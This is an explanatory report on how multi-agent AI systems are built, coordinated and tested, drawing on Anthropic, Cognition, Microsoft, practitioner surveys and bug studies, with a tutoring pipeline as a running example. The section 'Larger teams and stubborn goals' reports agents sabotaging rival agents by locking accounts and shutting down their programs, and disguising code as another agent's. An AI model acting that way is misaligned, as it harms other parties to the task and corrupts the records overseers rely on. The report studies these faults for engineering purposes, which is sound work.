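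The team also used far more tokens, nearly four times as many as a single agent if Anthropic's typical figures apply. Anthropic says a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to apply enough tokens to a problem. The crucial comparison is therefore with a single agent given the same token budget. Kim and colleagues matched token budgets and found at best a small gain from multiple agents on web research. Their tasks and models were different, but their result suggests that much of Anthropic's gain may come from the extra tokens.

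Anthropic sells tokens, so it has a commercial interest in designs that use many tokens. It nonetheless openly reports costs and faults. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's description of early versions in which agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. The developers addressed these faults mainly by changing the prompts. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

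The developers watched simulated runs one step at a time to find such faults, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Multi-agent research system*. Human testers noticed that early agents preferred search-optimised websites over academic papers, a bias the automated scores had missed. The lead agent still had to wait for all its subagents to finish, and letting them run freely would make it harder to coordinate them and handle their errors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

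### Cognition's case against parallel agents

In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the essay's two principles. The first is to share context, including full agent traces, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions" and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

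Cognition's example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent, asked to build the background, produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another, asked to build the bird, produces one that doesn't match, and a final agent has to combine the two. Both subagents follow their instructions, but each has to choose a visual style, and neither reports its choice or sees the other's work. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan similarly compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

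This kind of conflict is harder to settle than the open disagreement between a tutor agent and a motivational agent, because an arbitration rule can only settle a conflict that the system has detected. For example, the tutor agent might write a hint assuming that the learner will retry the sum at once, while the motivational agent suggests an easier exercise assuming that the learner needs a break. Neither proposal explicitly contradicts the other, so an orchestrator that checks for contradictions may combine them. The learner would then receive a hint for one sum and a suggestion to do another.

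Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* describes Cognition's alternative, in which one main agent holds the full context and carries out the steps in order, and the system compresses the history when it grows too long. This compression can lose a decision that matters later.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that multi-agent systems that mainly read are easier to build than those that write. Two subagents can safely read the same web page, but they can break a program if they both edit it. Anthropic had itself written that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time.

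Several tutoring agents could safely read the learner's past work at the same time, but letting each write part of the reply risks the conflict that Cognition describes.

### Cognition's change of view

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that the field had changed and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, these designs share the rule that only one agent writes at a time and the others contribute "intelligence, not actions".

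In one of three designs, a reviewer agent reads finished code with a clean context. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed change to a program), 58% of them severe. In the second design, the working agent consults other leading models. In the third, a manager agent directs tasks that last up to a week and span several pull requests. Communication and delegation between agents remain difficult, and Cognition thinks models need to be trained for them.

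Cognition's first principle, that agents should share full traces, suits an agent that continues another's work and needs to know what was decided. A reviewer may do better without the reasoning that led to the mistake, which would explain why its clean context seems to contradict the principle. The figure of two bugs per pull request counts only repairs. The break-even formula also needs the rate of harm, which here would mean how often false alarms lead the writer to change correct code.

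Under the rule, the tutor agent in the fractions lesson would write the whole reply and the motivational agent would only comment on drafts, so every sentence would have one writer.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes 16 agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked at the same time to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel. The project was a test of what the model could do, not a product with users.

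The team had no orchestrator. Each agent chose its own tasks and claimed each one by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that stored the code and its history, forced the second to choose another. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicated code, making the compiler faster, criticising the design or writing the documentation.

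Claiming tasks prevented duplicated work only while there were many separate tasks. It failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which Carlini describes as one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini's solution also located the faults. It used GCC, a compiler known to work, as a reference. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the randomly chosen files were free of faults. If it didn't, the program switched some of them to GCC and tried again until it had narrowed the fault down. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

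Some files worked separately and failed only when combined. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, shows how a search can find these files by testing part of the suspect group, then the rest, and then pairs if neither part fails alone. Twenty suspect files make 190 pairs, so it helps to shrink the group first.

This method replaces a suspect part with a correct one and checks whether the failure disappears, a replay that remains hypothetical in most failure-attribution studies. A tutoring system has no equivalent of GCC, but developers could approximate one by replacing a single agent's output with a teacher's and letting the other agents continue. If the reply becomes good when a teacher supplies the diagnosis, the diagnostic agent is the likely source of the fault.

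Automatic tests were the main protection for finished code. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a system that ran tests on every change and enforced the results more strictly. Attempts to remove the compiler's remaining limitations still often broke something that had worked. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely true.

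### Larger teams and stubborn goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a series of experiments with larger teams of agents. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and an arbiter agent made the final decision on each finding. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents assigned to fixed sections of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

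About half of the flaws the team found were outside the sections that the separate agents had to search. Within those sections, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable for the tokens used, so the team's advantage came largely from being free to choose where to look. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so running both found more than running either alone.

Working on one product was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another prescribed roles such as artistic direction and play-testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive. All the games were bad, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

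How the agents divided the work depended heavily on the model. In teams of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but finished few, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their work. Keeping to separate files prevents agents from undoing each other's changes, but a three-sentence tutoring reply can't be divided that way.

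Agents that held different information often failed to pool it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A diagnostic agent that alone knew about a learner's earlier mistakes would face the same difficulty, since it would have to recognise that they mattered and then persuade the other agents.

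Anthropic based one test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents on every model soon sabotaged their rivals, for example by locking their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their programs. On Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

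Some agents also disguised their code as another agent's. A trace based on the names agents give themselves would then attribute the code to the wrong agent, so the surrounding system should record each agent's identity. The agents had far more control over their machines than a tutoring agent needs, but the problem arose because they had incompatible instructions and nobody to decide between them, which could happen in any pipeline without an arbitration rule.

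### Testing a pipeline stage by stage

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a system for a large company in which a router sends each question to one or more specialist agents. Experts labelled test questions with the correct agents, the correct documents and a reference answer. To find faults, the engineers checked the routing first, then tested the document search on correctly routed questions only, and judged the answers last.

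Checking the stages in this order keeps the engineers from blaming a specialist for a question it should never have received. It also shows them where repairs will help. If the router is right 85% of the time and the two later stages 90% each, all three stages handle only about 69% of questions correctly. The engineers raised the router's accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s by studying which kinds of question it got wrong. They do not report how much the final answers improved.

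*Methodological insights from the development of a multi-agent system with LLMs* describes a small project at Humboldt University in Berlin, in which one agent talks to the user and another maintains the outline of a presentation. The agents first exchanged free text, which caused too many errors. The developers replaced it with messages in a fixed format, which also let the outline agent send questions back. They report significantly better results but give no figures. As in Barrak's experiment, more than one thing changed at once, in this case the message format and the outline agent's ability to ask questions.

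### What surveys of practitioners count

Individual reports cannot show how common these designs are. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or final trials.

Builders accepted less capable agents in exchange for control. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a workflow with steps laid out in advance. In one insurance system, the agent always looks up coverage, then reviews medical need, then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five.

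The survey also found that 59% of systems used more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 13 systems. It doesn't show how many systems used multiple agents, because two agents can run on the same model, as they did in CAMEL, and a single voice agent may combine a language model with a separate speech model. Some teams kept an old model running alongside a new one only because the upgrade had broken part of their workflow.

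Tutoring systems have to respond faster than most of the systems described here. Two thirds of respondents could tolerate waits of minutes or longer, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. The 38-second wait that made WGU Labs' first design unworkable would have been acceptable in most of the other systems.

People do most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human review and 52% on an LLM judge. Every interviewed team that used a judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the answers that the judge rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own.

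Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, and companies chose whether to take part. The researchers present the results as a description of leading practice, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

### Bug reports from agent frameworks

Public bug reports are less selective than company blogs, because anyone can file one. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,813 closed reports from eight frameworks, including AutoGen, CrewAI and LangChain. Developers had labelled 22% as bugs, 14% as infrastructure, 11% as data processing and 10% as agent issues. A report could have several labels.

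The study's summary describes the 10% as "agent coordination challenges", but the label also covers planning, chat history, tool use and the behaviour of single agents, so coordination faults must make up less than 10%. Three quarters of the reports come from two projects, Haystack and Semantic Kernel. Haystack has been developed steadily since 2020 and is used mainly for document search. The typical repair took about a day in the fastest project and more than ten days in the slowest, though a minority of reports took much longer.

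These numbers are of little use for judging the pipelines that companies run, because faults in a company's own code never appear on a public list. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own code instead of using a framework, and two had abandoned a framework such as CrewAI before going into production.

Studies that collect solved problems are also biased, because they leave out coordination faults that nobody could fix. *SelfHeal* (2026) analyses how developers fixed 930 bugs, most of them from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and excludes posts without a known solution. Both *SelfHeal* and *When Agents Fail* (2026), which examines which component of an agent is most prone to bugs, found posts by searching for names such as LangChain and OpenAI. These searches return posts about programs with one agent as well as programs with several.

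*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects reports of bugs in which the software around a model fails only after the model gives a particular response. The reports come from two programming assistants, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and from LangChain and CrewAI. These bugs are especially hard to track down. An orchestrator might work for weeks and then crash when the tutor agent puts a fraction where the program expects a whole number, and running the lesson again may produce a different response and no crash. If the trace contains the original response, a developer can feed it back into the program and reproduce the fault without calling the model.
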